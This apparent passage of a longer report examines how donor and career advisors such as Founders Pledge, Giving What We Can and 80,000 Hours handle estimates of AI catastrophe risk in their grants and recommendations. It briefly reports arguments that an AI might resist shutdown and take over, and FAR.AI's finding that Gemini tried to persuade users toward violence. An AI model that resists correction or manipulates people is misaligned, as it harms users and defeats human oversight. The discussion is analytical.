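Barnett's objection to another passage is stronger. Barnes wrote that people must give a powerful AI the right objective, and get the AI to adopt it, "on the first try". Otherwise the AI would expect people to shut it down and would try to stop them first. Barnett answered that the first general systems will probably be too weak to overpower humanity, so developers will have many chances to learn from failures. Carlsmith similarly expected smaller incidents to alert people to the problem. Barnett also argued that an AI with unusual goals could usually pursue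 them through trade and the law, as most people do. If he is right, the risk of takeover is lower than the technical report's argument suggests, but the announcement gave no figure for its readers to adjust.

### From four focus areas to four organisations

Barnes recommends four kinds of work and one organisation for each.

| Focus area | Organisation | What it does | Main reasons for the recommendation |
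|---|---|---|---|
| Global resilience | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advises the British government on AI, biosecurity and risk management | Britain has economic and diplomatic power and particular influence over new technology |
| Government capacity | Institute for Law and AI | Studies AI law and advises legislators | Lawmakers need its legal expertise, and people it trained have gone on to influential positions |
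| Coordination | Effective Institutions Project | Connects AI companies, governments, researchers and donors | It can reach groups that seldom work together, including large mainstream donors |
| Technical safety | FAR AI | Researches how to make AI systems robust and aligned, and holds workshops | The field is neglected, and its work has influenced research at major AI companies |

Resilience here means preparing in case prevention fails. The condensed report suggests contingency plans for an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, and infrastructure that would make such a system easier to shut down.

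Founders Pledge was already recommending the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in August 2023, ten months before the guide came out. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* bases the recommendation on the importance of British policy for several kinds of extreme risk. At least one of the four recommendations therefore didn't originate in the guide's analysis of AI.

Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* focuses mostly on the organisation in making the case for funding it. It describes a shortage of people who can write precise AI laws that survive a legal challenge, and explains that more money would pay for operations staff and further research. It mentions AI's dangers only as risks that might "affect the trajectory of human civilization".

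Founders Pledge wrote more about the danger when it recommended the other two. *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* says there is a "reasonable chance" that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. It then lists possible harms, from biological attacks to extreme concentrations of wealth, and ends with the worry that AI could disempower or destroy humanity by accident. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* says badly aligned systems "could lead to global catastrophes", wording that is consistent with a probability of 0.5% or 50%.

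Neither the announcements nor the pages for these three organisations use a probability of catastrophe to connect the problem to the recommendation. The total risk may not matter much for choosing among AI charities anyway. Suppose the risk from AI is 5%, of which four percentage points come from power-seeking systems and one from misuse by people. A project that removes a hundredth of the power-seeking risk lowers the total by 0.04 points, and one that removes a hundredth of the misuse risk lowers it by 0.01. The first project is four times as valuable, and it would still be if every figure doubled.

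The split between misuse and power-seeking affects which project is better to fund. If misuse accounted for four points and power-seeking for one, it would be the second project. FAR AI's alignment research is worth most to a donor who finds Carlsmith's argument convincing, while a better-prepared government could help with either danger. Donors who are unsure about the split have some reason to support more than one of the four areas, but the announcement does not include this point.

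### How impact multipliers rank grants

In its 2023 report on biological risks, Founders Pledge had explained a way to choose grants under this kind of uncertainty. The method uses "impact multipliers", which Founders Pledge describes as "quasi-quantitative heuristics", or partly numerical rules of thumb. A grantmaker looks for features that should make one opportunity several times better than another, instead of calculating how many lives a grant will save.

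That report's most important feature is its focus on the worst cases. Founders Pledge argues that the most extreme pandemics would be disproportionately worse than others and that funders disproportionately neglect them. Its researchers interviewed policymakers, including Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation and a former White House official, who spoke of "pandemic fatigue" after COVID-19. The researchers concluded that donors should prepare for scenarios in which the usual protections have already failed. They also favoured defences that work against many pathogens, partly because discussing them doesn't require publishing details that could help someone make a weapon.

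An invented example shows how multipliers work. Suppose an extreme pandemic would kill 100 times as many people as an ordinary one but is a twentieth as likely. Its expected death toll is then five times as high. If preparing for it gets a tenth as much money, and doubling the money for either problem would solve the same share of it, an extra dollar does 50 times as much good when spent on the extreme pandemic. The multiplier is still 50 if both pandemics are half as likely, so people who disagree about the overall level of risk can still agree on the ranking.

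They do have to agree on the relative probabilities, and with AI that may be no easier. Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that a trillion-dollar AI disaster would end in a permanent loss of human power was eight times that of the superforecasters who read his report. A multiplier for concentrating on the worst AI disasters would therefore be eight times as large if it used his numbers.

Errors in multipliers also compound. If each of four multipliers could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be 16 times too high or too low. Overlap between multipliers can also distort their product. A scenario may be neglected mainly because it is so extreme, so a grantmaker who treats "extreme" and "neglected" as separate advantages may count the same feature twice.

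Founders Pledge doesn't mention impact multipliers in its announcements of the AI guide or its pages for the Institute for Law and AI, the Effective Institutions Project and FAR AI, but some of the reasoning is similar. It gives the same advice about AI that it gave about pandemics, which is to plan for threats that get past preventive measures. Its description of FAR AI's subject as "high-leverage" and neglected also sounds like a judgement based on multipliers. However, it doesn't quantify these advantages or combine them there, so readers can't check a result.

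### What the fund tells donors about AI

The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund covers several dangers, so its managers have to choose between AI and other problems as well as among AI projects. In *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, Founders Pledge promised a special emphasis on relations between great powers. It offered the fund to "both longtermists and non-longtermists", meaning donors who give great weight to people in the distant future and donors who don't. A precise probability of existential catastrophe is less important to this pitch because a disaster that killed hundreds of millions would matter to both groups.

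Descriptions of the fund are less precise about which event they refer to. Giving Compass' *The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, a page on a site for American donors, lists advanced AI as one of five "existential risks", then in the next paragraph calls the same five "global catastrophic risks" that could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. A donor could easily conclude that the two terms mean the same thing.

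On its website, Founders Pledge now puts AI first among the dangers and warns that advanced systems are "arriving sooner than expected". The passage on biosecurity warns that advances in the field could lead to extinction, especially in combination with advanced AI. The passage on AI safety doesn't mention extinction and is about institutions that can't keep up with the technology, which is a milder concern than Carlsmith's account of humanity permanently losing control.

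The fund's central claim is that the world can't get safely through the arrival of transformative technology unless great powers cooperate. To show how neglected this work is, Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. It gives donors no comparable figure for the size of the AI risk that such diplomacy might reduce.

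Some donors seem comfortable with that. Jean-Baptiste Rudelle told Founders Pledge that he gave because advanced AI and geopolitical tension make this decade "uniquely decisive", and that he wanted to reduce "tail risks" (unlikely but extreme outcomes). Another donor compared his giving to venture investing, where a few successes pay for many failures.

### How much of the money went to AI in 2025

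According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), donors gave the fund $8.25 million that year, about three quarters of all the money it had received. The fund granted $1.68 million to ten projects and had $7.46 million available in early December. It had granted $3.57 million since its launch, about 1% of the $323 million that Founders Pledge had moved to charities in ten years, according to *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants*. However, members can also give to AI charities directly.

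The share that went to AI depends on how a reader counts grants that combine AI with another danger.

| Subject | Recipients in 2025 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly AI | Center for a New American Security, Institute for Security and Technology, Tarbell Center, Brookings–Hoover | $540,000 | 32% |
| AI combined with biosecurity or arms control | INHR, Institute for Progress, Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $450,000 | 27% |
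| Mainly nuclear weapons and conflict | Nonproliferation Studies–American Enterprise Institute, Pacific Forum, Inter Mediate | $690,000 | 41% |

AI therefore received between about a third and three fifths of the money. Most of these grants paid for conversations between experts and officials. The Center for a New American Security received $250,000 to bring together people from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose industries make much of the equipment needed for advanced AI. INHR received $200,000 for talks between American and Chinese experts on AI agents, AGI and the combination of AI with biology. The Tarbell Center received $100,000 for journalism. None of the ten grants paid for technical alignment research, and none went to the four organisations recommended in 2024.

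The largest grant, $400,000, paid for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun. The biosecurity report shows the same preference for preparing in case prevention fails. Founders Pledge developed the project with one of the researchers who would carry it out.

These grants show that the fund didn't simply divide its money by the probability of existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate for unaligned AI was a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, yet nuclear projects received about two fifths of the money. The grants are still reasonable, because the fund also counts disasters that kill hundreds of millions, and nuclear war is much more likely to do that than to end humanity's prospects. Good nuclear projects may also be short of money, and talks between rival powers could reduce several risks at once.

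An earlier AI grant had a similar purpose. According to Founders Pledge, the fund and other donors together gave $300,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to work on the catastrophic risks of AI competition between the United States and China.

### The AI grants of 2026

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five AI grants, which focused more directly on the technology than the fund's earlier grants did.

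| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for the European Union's AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month programme of manipulation tests for the AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
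| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

The grants total $1,164,600. Founders Pledge credits its fund with directing over $1 million, but its notes show that $200,000 of the total came from its wider community, so the fund itself contributed $964,600, about 13% of the balance it reported in December. The recipients included FAR.AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two of the four organisations from the 2024 guide.

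Sammy Martin, who wrote the post, explains that the fund gave the money because the risks of frontier AI are "no longer hypothetical". His main evidence is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos can break into computer networks without human help. This is stronger evidence than a forecast, but it applies only to cyberattacks. Martin writes that models able to help develop catastrophic bioweapons, or to undermine human oversight, "are predicted to follow over the next few years". Undermining human oversight is the danger closest to Carlsmith's, and the case for it still depends on a prediction. Readers can't check that prediction because Martin doesn't name the forecasters or give their probabilities.

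Martin justifies the grants by pointing to two weaknesses in how governments deal with AI. Regulators have the authority to test models but lack the staff and methods to do it well, and politicians could dismantle safety institutions that took years to build. He argues, for example, that defending Britain's institutions now would cost far less than rebuilding them later. This cost comparison resembles an impact multiplier and does not require an estimate of the total risk.

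FAR.AI, which received the largest grant, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Barnes's technical report includes manipulation among the ways an AI might take over, so the work is somewhat relevant to power-seeking. But Gemini was following a user's instructions. A model that refuses such instructions might still manipulate people to reach its own goals, and the fall in compliance doesn't measure how much that risk has changed.

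## Giving What We Can: relying on other evaluators' judgement

Unlike Founders Pledge, which researches AI charities itself, Giving What We Can decides which evaluators and grantmakers to trust and passes their choices on to donors. On its main pages about AI and global catastrophic risks, it makes its case without giving a probability of an AI catastrophe in the main text. Donors could find one in a 2023 blog post, and a staff member once used Toby Ord's estimate of total existential risk to answer a question about discount rates.

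### The AI page

Michael Townsend, then a researcher at Giving What We Can, wrote its AI page, *Beneficial artificial intelligence*, in December 2021. He argues that AI will probably transform society and "poses some risk of ending it". He cites Ord for the claim that misaligned AI is an existential risk, but leaves out Ord's estimate of 1 in 10.

The main text gives a likelihood only for the arrival of AGI, which Townsend reports most AI experts think is more likely than not this century. He adds that the experts hadn't thought much about the question and that some gave inconsistent answers when the wording changed. Donors therefore get a fair warning about the timing forecast, but nothing comparable about the chance of a disaster. Townsend explains the danger with examples. In one, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer kills the patients, because that also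 gets rid of the cancer.

Townsend was more doubtful about the value of donating than the page suggests. He concedes there that AI has a smaller funding gap than Giving What We Can's other high-priority causes, and that nobody can yet tell whether the problems are solvable. But he concludes that more money could make a difference, and recommends two organisations, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Research notes for "Beneficial artificial intelligence"* (Townsend, 2021), he wrote that he was most uncertain about whether donations to these two would reduce the risk. He thought they might be short of skilled people rather than money, and that the question needed more research.

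According to the same notes, he drew mainly on work by Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. So a donor who reads both the AI page and Founders Pledge's site is partly reading the same research twice.

### What survived of the figures

Giving What We Can adapted *Rapid progress in AI* (2023) from an article by the German donation advisor Effektiv Spenden. The post appeared three days after leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The post describes the exact risk as uncertain and reports that nearly 50% of AI researchers in a 2022 study put the risk of AI "ultimately leading to humanity's extinction" at 10% or more.

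The result matches the 48% in the AI Impacts survey, but the post narrows "extremely bad" outcomes to extinction and leaves out the assumption that human-level AI would exist. It also omits the median answer of 5%, which is half the 10% that a reader is likely to remember.

On its page about CHAI, Giving What We Can instead reports Ord's view without a number, saying that he considers misaligned AI "the biggest threat to humanity's survival this century". This ranking would be the same if all of Ord's estimates were ten times smaller, so it doesn't indicate the size of the risk. It also turns his estimate of existential catastrophe into a narrower claim about survival.

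| Part | 2023 post, from the AI Impacts survey | CHAI page, from Ord | Staff member's reply, from Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Nearly 50% of researchers gave 10% or more | None, only "the biggest threat" | 1 in 6 for all existential risks |
| Event | Hardened from "extremely bad" outcomes to extinction | Hardened from existential catastrophe to a threat to survival | Kept |
| Period | Kept, since the original gave none | Shortened from 100 years to "this century" | Kept |
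| Conditions | Dropped the assumption of human-level AI | None to keep | None to keep |
| Whose belief | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Spread | Kept the share giving 10% or more, dropped the median | Dropped | Dropped |

Giving What We Can rarely cites even figures like these. Its *April news* promotes AI safety to subscribers by pointing to the scenario *AI 2027* and to what "many experts" believe, so readers can see where the worry comes from but can't check how strong it is.

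### How the catastrophic-risk page changed

Giving What We Can renamed its broader page from *Safeguarding the long-term future* to *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. It says it changed the title to reflect the causes and organisations it now recommends.

| | Older edition, undated | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats in the opening | Nuclear catastrophes, runaway climate change, engineered pandemics | Nuclear catastrophes, uncontrollable AI, engineered pandemics | The same as in March |
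| Main areas of work | Climate, pandemics, AI, nuclear security | Pandemics, AI, nuclear security | The same as in March |
| Worst result of unsafe AI | "Maybe ending" humanity | "Maybe even ending our civilisation" | The same as in March |
| Probability of AI catastrophe | None | None | None |
| Recommendations | Founders Pledge's top charities, and several funds | More than one outside fund, and its own | Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and its own |

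AI replaced climate change in the opening list, but Giving What We Can didn't add an estimate to justify the switch. It no longer recommends climate charities because it hasn't yet assessed any evaluators in that field, so their removal doesn't imply a lower estimate of climate risk. The new wording about AI is slightly softer, since civilisation could end without everyone dying.

Both the older and newer editions of the page cite Ord for his view that engineered pandemics are among the biggest risks, but he put the risk from AI three times as high. A reader who knew Ord's views only from this page could easily think that pandemics worried him most.

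Giving What We Can is more cautious about whether donations work. In the page's August edition, it warns that the evidence is weaker than for its other high-priority causes, and that nobody can test whether a project prevented an existential catastrophe. It says donors might reasonably prefer global health if they want to feel confident of making a concrete difference.

### How a fund manager's belief reaches donors

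Since 2023, Giving What We Can has recommended only funds and charities backed by evaluators it has assessed and decided to rely on. It also runs its own Risks and Resilience Fund for donors who don't want to choose. When it launched this and two similar funds, it described them as "advised" by evaluators. It explained in a note that this nearly always means passing the money to the evaluators' own funds or recommendations.

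Until 2026, Giving What We Can normally split the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between two other funds. EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, ran the Emerging Challenges Fund, which favoured larger organisations whose work ordinary donors could understand. The Risks and Resilience Fund's grants have totalled about $1.45 million, £430,000 and €120,000 since early 2024.

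The split between AI and other dangers therefore depended on the two managers. Suppose a donor gave $1,000 through Giving What We Can, divided equally between them. If one manager gave 80% of its money to AI projects and the other gave 50%, $650 of the donation would go to AI. If the first manager became more worried about AI and gave all its money to AI projects, that would rise to $750, although the page the donor saw might not have changed.

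Donors may see only a very general statement of a fund manager's beliefs. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* reports that Longview believes "the next decade brings significant challenges" from new technologies. Donors would have to ask to find out how likely Longview thinks an AI catastrophe is.

Donors can benefit from relying on a specialist because someone who sees many applications can spot good projects that a donor would miss, and because AI changes too quickly for most people to follow. A donor might also sensibly rely on someone else's estimate of the risk, but would need to know that the estimate affected the choice.

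### What the 2023 assessments tested

To choose which evaluators to assess for *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can surveyed 16 fundraising organisations and looked at where its donors already gave. It decided to examine two evaluators for each cause. The researchers started with a standard list of questions, picked out the ones most likely to affect their decision, and discussed their findings with the evaluator. They spent about ten working days on each evaluator, including planning.

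They concluded that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic selection process and room for more money. They also wanted it to keep better records of its reasons for grants and answer applicants faster. None of these published findings is about whether the fund's managers had estimated AI risk well.

The assessment of the Emerging Challenges Fund is available in full. In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) examined Longview's internal procedures, its list of advisers and the reasoning behind some of its grants. He looked for a clear account of how each grant would help, arguments against it, and evidence that Longview had considered whether someone else would fund it.

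One anonymous grant was in a technical area the researchers didn't know well. Longview had consulted two independent advisers and a previous funder, and Townsend found its reasoning logical, but he had to defer to Longview and its advisers "for most of the key premises". His check tested whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and an evaluator could pass it even if its risk estimate was far too high or too low.

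Townsend did check some forecasts. Longview had predicted how another grantee would perform, and public information showed that the grantee had met or exceeded those expectations. This is useful evidence about Longview's judgement of organisations, but correctly predicting a charity's progress over a few years provides little evidence about the chance of an AI takeover.

The team wrote its standard questions before assessing any evaluators. The questions cover an evaluator's worldview, its "decision-relevant views/assumptions" and how it deals with uncertainty, so they could have led to a test of risk estimates. None is specifically about how likely the managers think a catastrophe is, or why. Longview also had no set measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed standard for approving one. It ranked the options informally, so the researchers had no formula to check for a probability.

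Giving What We Can was able to examine GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, more closely. It checked GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations, found mostly minor problems, and noted how much some results depended on subjective judgements. One reader later complained that by presenting the recommendations together, Giving What We Can had made the Long-Term Future Fund look as well vetted as GiveWell. Townsend, who had since left Giving What We Can, replied that the organisation aimed to help donors do the most good given their own worldview, and that someone very worried about AI might still prefer the less thoroughly vetted fund. The reply makes sense for donors who already have a view of the risk, but newcomers would need help forming one.

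Townsend disclosed a serious conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it, and written its public reports. Both organisations were also projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. During the assessment, Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications.

Townsend also found that Longview had considered a grant's possible harms, or arguments against it, in almost every case where he could see the internal reasoning. The public reports left these out, and he attributed the omission largely to Giving What We Can, which wrote the reports. Donors therefore received a more favourable account of the grants than the people who approved them did.

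### What it recommended for AI in 2026

The two assessed funds closed in 2026. Longview Philanthropy said it closed its Emerging Challenges Fund to concentrate on advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022. EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a narrower purpose.

According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators in its search for replacements, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. It aimed to finish assessing that fund by December 2026 and to assess others in early 2027. Until then, Giving What We Can's own fund is the only option it recommends for donors who want to reduce AI risk.

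| Option | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks and Resilience Fund | Recommended, but Giving What We Can may hold donations received since October until early 2027 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Available to donors, but not assessed or recommended |
| Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Available to donors, but not assessed or recommended |
| CHAI | Available to donors, but no longer recommended |

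The AI page doesn't match this list, because its text still recommends CHAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Giving What We Can had endorsed CHAI because of Founders Pledge's research, and dropped CHAI without finding anything wrong with it. Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* gives the same explanation for removing the Founders Pledge fund. In 2023 the researchers hoped to assess that fund in 2024, but by autumn 2026 they hadn't.

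Giving What We Can sounds more certain in *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, an appeal to donors that begins with unsafe AI. It says its researchers have "vetted the best giving options in this area". They had vetted two funds three years earlier, and both are now closing. To its credit, Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* says clearly that the assessment of the old fund doesn't apply to the new one.

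If the new fund passes its assessment in 2027, donors will rely on a manager with stronger views about priorities. EA Funds plans to support biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI, because it sees fewer opportunities in other projects and lacks the expertise to judge them. It says the fund may suit donors who want to support early-stage projects, think new organisations must exist before an expected surge in donations, and accept that most grants will achieve little. It doesn't ask donors to accept any particular probability of catastrophe. Lowe Lundin, who runs the fund, reviewed Giving What We Can's AI page in 2021, so the assessors will again be evaluating someone they know.

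### Turning 1 in 6 into 0.18% a year

When Giving What We Can estimated its own impact, it valued future donations using a discount rate, the percentage by which a donation's value falls for each year of delay. Its best guess was 3.5% a year, taken from British government guidance, and its more conservative figure was 5%. Someone asked how existential risk affected this choice, since a donation planned for 2050 is worth nothing if humanity doesn't last that long.

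A member of the research team answered with Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe in the next hundred years. That leaves a 5 in 6 chance, or 83.3%, of avoiding one. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in any one year is the 100th root of 0.833.

Annual risk = 1 − (1 − 1/6)^(1/100) = 0.0018, or about 0.18%

The researcher's reply first gave the annual risk as 0.02, and the questioner asked whether it should be 2%. The researcher corrected it to 0.0018 (0.18%), about a twentieth of the 3.5% discount rate. The 1 in 6 estimate behind that figure covers every existential risk, including pandemics and nuclear war. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI alone comes to about 0.11% a year.

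The table applies each rate to a future donation of $1,000.

| Years until the donation | Value after Ord's total risk only | Value after the 3.5% discount only | Value after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $982 | $709 | $696 |
| 30 | $947 | $356 | $337 |

A large risk of catastrophe over a century justifies only a small annual discount rate because the risk is spread over so many years. A 50% risk, for example, comes to 0.69% a year. A 3.5% rate compounds to a much bigger reduction, so catastrophe alone would justify it only if the risk over the century were about 97%.

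The result would change if the danger were concentrated in the near future. A 30% chance of catastrophe within ten years is about 3.5% a year, matching the discount rate, and a 50% chance is 6.7%. Someone who expects very powerful AI soon and thinks it is likely to end in disaster would therefore have good reason to value later donations much less.

The risk would also matter more to someone who used no other discount and counted benefits far into the future. At 0.18% a year, the expected time until a catastrophe is about 550 years, and halving the risk would double it. With the 3.5% rate, that doubling makes little difference, because benefits a century away count only about 3% as much as benefits today.

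The questioner still felt that a discount rate failed to capture how bad a catastrophe would be. The objection is sound, because the calculation measures only how a catastrophe would reduce the value of other donations, not the value of preventing the catastrophe itself. A risk too small to matter in valuing a pledge can still be large enough to make prevention a priority. If every existential catastrophe meant extinction, a 0.18% annual risk to eight billion people would amount to nearly 15 million expected deaths a year.

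## Testing how far a recommendation depends on the figure

When an advisor presents a risk estimate as firmer than it is, the mistake matters most if the correct figure would have led to different advice. A reader can test this by lowering the figure until the recommendation changes. 80,000 Hours implies that its recommendation would hold even if the figure were much lower. In its profile on power-seeking AI, it argues that even a 1% chance of something as bad as human extinction is "worth taking very seriously". If 1% is enough to justify the recommendation, it makes little difference whether Carlsmith's estimate was 5% or 10%.

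### The threshold argument and its premises

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two of the sceptics 80,000 Hours discusses, have argued that AI is easy to control, but they still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. 80,000 Hours replies that people who thought their plane had a 1% chance of crashing would want someone to make it safer.

The plane comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the risk from AI, but someone choosing a career needs to know whether AI deserves their work more than malaria or pandemics do. To conclude from a 1% risk that it does, an advisor has to assume that the work lowers the risk, that the 1% estimate is reliable, and that work on other causes would do less good. The comparison makes these assumptions easy to overlook because engineers know how to make planes safer, airlines can count crashes, and nothing else competes for the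 repair crew's time while passengers are in danger.

It is less clear that work on AI lowers the risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, most respondents thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. A reader of Hilton's 2022 profile asked whether safety research might make things worse. Research that makes AI more reliable or easier to understand also makes it more useful, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. Someone replying on Hilton's behalf agreed that this counted against a career in the field, but not decisively, because people who try to make AI safer should succeed more often than they do harm. That seems likely, but the resulting reduction in risk could be large or almost zero.

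Small estimates are also more sensitive to error than large ones. An error of 0.9 percentage points turns 10% into 9.1%, but 1% into 0.1%. Someone may also say "1%" just to avoid saying "never". David Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, put the risk at 0.00002%. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, expected deaths would be 1,600 at his estimate and 80 million at 1%.

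Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, make a threshold argument and state its premises explicitly. They propose a package of American measures, costing less than $400 billion over ten years, against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume the package would lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life, and a steep discount for delay, they calculate a benefit of $646 billion.

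The package would therefore break even if it lowered the risk by 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley write that their risk estimates often need only "exceed some low value", but that value depends on what the measures can achieve. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, so the package would have to remove a thirtieth of it to break even. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of it. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the result for the whole package isn't much evidence about the AI part.

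### A worked ranking against global health

The same approach can compare AI with health charities. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its current career guide, reports that some of these charities can save a child's life for $3,000. If that price held, $1 billion would save about 333,000 lives. The guide gives about $1 billion as an upper estimate of annual spending on AI alignment and control, so another $1 billion would double it.

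For simplicity, the table assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The three columns on the right show how many lives the extra $1 billion would save in expectation if doubling the spending removed 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | 1% removed | 0.1% removed | 0.01% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (80,000 Hours, 2022) | 800 million | 8 million | 800,000 | 80,000 |
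| 5% (Carlsmith, 2021) | 400 million | 4 million | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| 1% (Belrose and Pope) | 80 million | 800,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 30.4 million | 304,000 | 30,400 | 3,040 |
| Risk at which AI equals global health | | 0.42% | 4.2% | 42% |

If doubling the spending removes 1% of the risk, AI ranks above global health at every estimate except the superforecasters', where it ranks slightly below. The threshold argument works in that case. If doubling removes only 0.1%, AI still ranks higher at 10% and 5% but far lower at 1%, so an advisor who turned 1% into 5% would reverse the ranking. If doubling removes 0.01%, AI ranks below global health at all four estimates. An advisor's assumption about tractability can therefore matter as much as the risk estimate, though it rarely appears in the headline.

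The career guide equates reducing "the chance of a risk that could kill everyone by 1%" with saving about 80 million lives, which could mislead someone doing this calculation. Its note shows that the 1% means one percentage point, such as a fall from 5% to 4%. Removing 1% of a 5% risk would save 4 million lives. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, even removing the entire risk would save only about 30 million.

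The table counts only people alive today, but 80,000 Hours also gives great weight to future generations. The guide imagines there could be a million such generations. Someone who shares that view could rank AI above global health in every cell. The ranking would then depend mainly on their ethics, and a more accurate risk estimate would hardly change it.

Counting future generations doesn't favour work on AI risk over work on another threat to humanity's survival, because preventing either disaster protects them. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3%, and the guide estimates that the world spends up to $10 billion a year on preventing the worst ones. AI risk gets a tenth of that funding. If doubling the money removed the same share of either risk, an extra dollar would do equal good in both fields at an AI risk of 0.3%. All four estimates in the table are higher, so they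 would favour AI. But the guide calls pandemics "an unusually solvable problem". If doubling the money removed ten times as large a share of the pandemic risk, the break-even point would rise to 3%. An extra dollar would then do more good on AI risk at the 10% and 5% estimates, but more on pandemics at 1% and 0.38%.

A fair comparison would take both estimates from the same forecaster, because someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.38% may also think Ord's figure for pandemics is much too high.

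### How many points a tenfold change was worth

80,000 Hours used to publish a scoring system that let readers check this more directly. It first appeared in April 2016, according to the organisation's *Prioritisation frameworks*. The system, described in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, adds up points for each problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability. Every two points stand for a tenfold difference. A problem scores 16 for scale if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and 14 if solving it would cut the risk by one.

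Raising the estimate of AI risk from 1% to 10% therefore added two points to the problem's score. 80,000 Hours treated a gap of three points or fewer between two problems as a close call, and was reasonably confident in the ranking only when the gap was at least four. By that standard, a tenfold error in the risk estimate couldn't turn a tie into a confident lead, but it could change which of two close problems ranked higher.

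Robert Wiblin's 2017 profile of AI gave the problem 15 points for scale, which corresponds to a risk of about 3%. The rubric adds 8 points for the field's funding at the time and 4 for solvability, for a total of 27. Wiblin's range for the risk was 1% to 10%, and the total would have been 26 at the low end and 28 at the high end. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would have been about 25.

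AI's lead over some causes was much larger. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI was over a thousand times as promising in the 2016 scores as health in poor countries, the lowest of ten areas. A factor of a thousand is six points, so the estimate of AI risk would have had to fall to about a thousandth of its value to close the gap. 80,000 Hours doubted that the real differences between problems were as large as its scores suggested. It also warns that the article and its measures of scale are partly out of date.

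### Ten times as many people

Neglectedness has changed by about as much as the risk estimates differ from each other. Hilton estimated in 2022 that around 300 people were working directly on reducing existential risks from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. The current profile and Qureshi's 2026 introduction both put the number working on major AI risks at "a few thousand".

If that means 3,000, the field has grown tenfold, and its neglectedness score on the old scale would have dropped from about 7 to about 5. Cutting the estimated risk from 10% to 1% would lower the score by the same amount. The drop is slightly larger when measured by spending. Hilton estimated that people spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks in 2020. The guide's figure of $1 billion is twenty times as much, which would take 2.6 points off the score, but AI stayed first throughout.

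Part of the growth comes from a change in who was counted. When a reader asked why so few people worked on the problem, Hilton explained that he had left out people still training for the field and his own time writing the profile. The newer figure of 3,000 includes people who work on other dangers from AI. A 2025 analysis that 80,000 Hours cites found about 1,100 people, 600 of them in technical research, at organisations that call their work AI safety, which is less than four times Hilton's estimate. The size of the growth is also uncertain because Hilton's interval ran from 100 to 1,500, so 3,000 is between two and thirty times the numbers in that range.

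80,000 Hours points out that the Nature Conservancy, just one of many environmental organisations, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. This shows that the AI field is still small, but not how much good a newcomer would do. If the field had grown tenfold since 2022 and nothing else had changed, a newcomer would do about a tenth as much good as in 2022.

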